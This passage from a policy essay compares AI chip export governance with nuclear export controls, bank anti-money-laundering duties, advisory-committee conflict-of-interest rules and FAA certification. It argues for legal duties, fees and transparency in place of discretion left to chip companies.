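The Nuclear Suppliers Group is made up of 48 governments whose countries supply nuclear goods. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own licensing laws. Since 1992, members have generally supplied reactors and fuel to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear activities. Companies can advise their governments but have no vote in the group.

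Licensing slowed the spread of nuclear technology without stopping it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that bought parts from European suppliers and had centrifuge components for Libya made in Malaysia, until American and European authorities intercepted a shipment in 2003. Commercial interests also influenced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although companies had no seat in it. In 2008 its members exempted India from the inspection requirement after a campaign by the United States, whose companies hoped to sell India reactors.

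Nuclear exports resemble AI chips in some important ways. In both cases, few countries make the most important equipment, much of it has civilian uses, and smugglers route it through third countries. Having governments decide and companies obey, as they do with nuclear exports, would also suit chips. But an inspector can measure nuclear material and compare the amount with a country's records, and nobody can measure an AI model's danger nearly as accurately.

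Export licensing also covers only sales abroad. A company that sells a reactor to an American utility doesn't have to judge whether the utility is competent, because the utility needs its own licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. American frontier labs need no federal licence to train a model, so a chip company has no equivalent licence to check.

### Banks

Banks are the closest model for a company that enforces rules on its customers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, writes standards that countries put into law. American banks have to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. They also need a compliance officer and independent tests of their controls. The penalties for breaking these rules can be severe. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering, agreed to pay about $3 billion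 and had to accept a cap on its American assets.

Despite the heavy penalties, the results have been modest. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, but the United Nations drugs office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of laundered money. That estimate doesn't count the criminals who were deterred, so the system may work better than the figure suggests. Banks have also reacted to the risk of fines by closing the accounts of whole categories of customers, including charities that work in war zones.

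A chip company facing similar fines might drop small cloud operators and university groups, which bring in little money, and keep the large labs, where an accident could do much more damage. Nvidia's tighter checks in Asia had a similar effect, since many of the buyers that failed them were small cloud operators.

Cloud operators are more like banks than chip designers are, because a bank sees its customers' transactions every day and a chip designer may see only a sale. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, called for cloud operators to verify foreign customers and report large training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend similar checks to American customers, and warned that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight unless several governments acted together.

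Nvidia has started to build the kind of compliance department that banks have. Huang told senators that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on national security and export controls. These are sensible steps, but they cover where the chips go. Nobody has asked the new officers to assess whether a customer can contain its AI agents.

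### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

Requiring advisers to disclose their interests is easy, but it does less to prevent bias than people hope. The US Food and Drug Administration has long asked members of its drug advisory committees about their financial ties. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health economist, examined their votes from 1997 to 2011. Members with no ties voted in favour of a drug's maker about 52 percent of the time, while members with ties only to that maker did so about 63 percent of the time. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no such bias.

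Nvidia owns shares in several competing labs, so it might not favour any one of them. But all of those labs need chips, so its investments don't offset one another on whether the whole industry should slow down. If Nvidia disclosed these investments, officials would at least know which of its opinions to discount most.

Public minutes would make it harder for companies to tell different people different things. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most committees that advise the US government to hold open meetings, keep detailed minutes and have a fair balance of members. Agencies can close meetings that involve secrets, and the Commerce Department's technical committees, where industry experts advise on export controls, have often met partly behind closed doors. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had classed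 experts as representatives of an interest group, which exempted them from conflict-of-interest checks. A committee on AI chips could publish minutes with design secrets removed and require disclosure from everyone who attends.

Officials also need their own engineers, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the regulator had not fully understood the flight-control system involved. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. AISI is a better example to follow, because its own staff investigated Mythos 5. A chip regulator would need people who could take a processor apart and try to fake its location.

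Such staff cost money, which governments don't always provide. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the new DNA policy but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids much of this difficulty because the law requires its licensees to pay fees that cover most of its budget. A fee of 0.1 percent on Nvidia's data centre sales would raise about $430 million a year at the current rate of sales. Nvidia couldn't threaten to withdraw a compulsory fee, as it could a donation.

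The most useful safeguard for enforcement is to replace a company's discretion with a legal duty. The law would specify what evidence justifies cutting off a lab, which agency weighs that evidence and how the lab can appeal. A chip company would have to stop sales to a lab when the government ordered it to, but could not decide for itself that the lab should be cut off. This would also protect suppliers from antitrust claims when they all refused to sell to the same lab.

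American export law already works roughly like this. The Commerce Department lists foreign organisations that suppliers can't sell certain goods to without a licence, and a listed organisation can ask to be removed. The department added Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the rules to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei's smartphone sales collapsed, and no supplier had to decide whether the company was dangerous. But Huawei later obtained TSMC-made chips through Sophgo and developed other sources in China, so a legal duty still needs enforcement.

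AI safety lacks an agency that can make the decision, though the European Commission comes closest. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand evaluations before a model reaches the market, restrict the model's access to the market and fine its developer, according to Stan. The EU would need a new law to require chip companies and cloud operators to act on such a decision, because the Commission's current powers apply to model providers.
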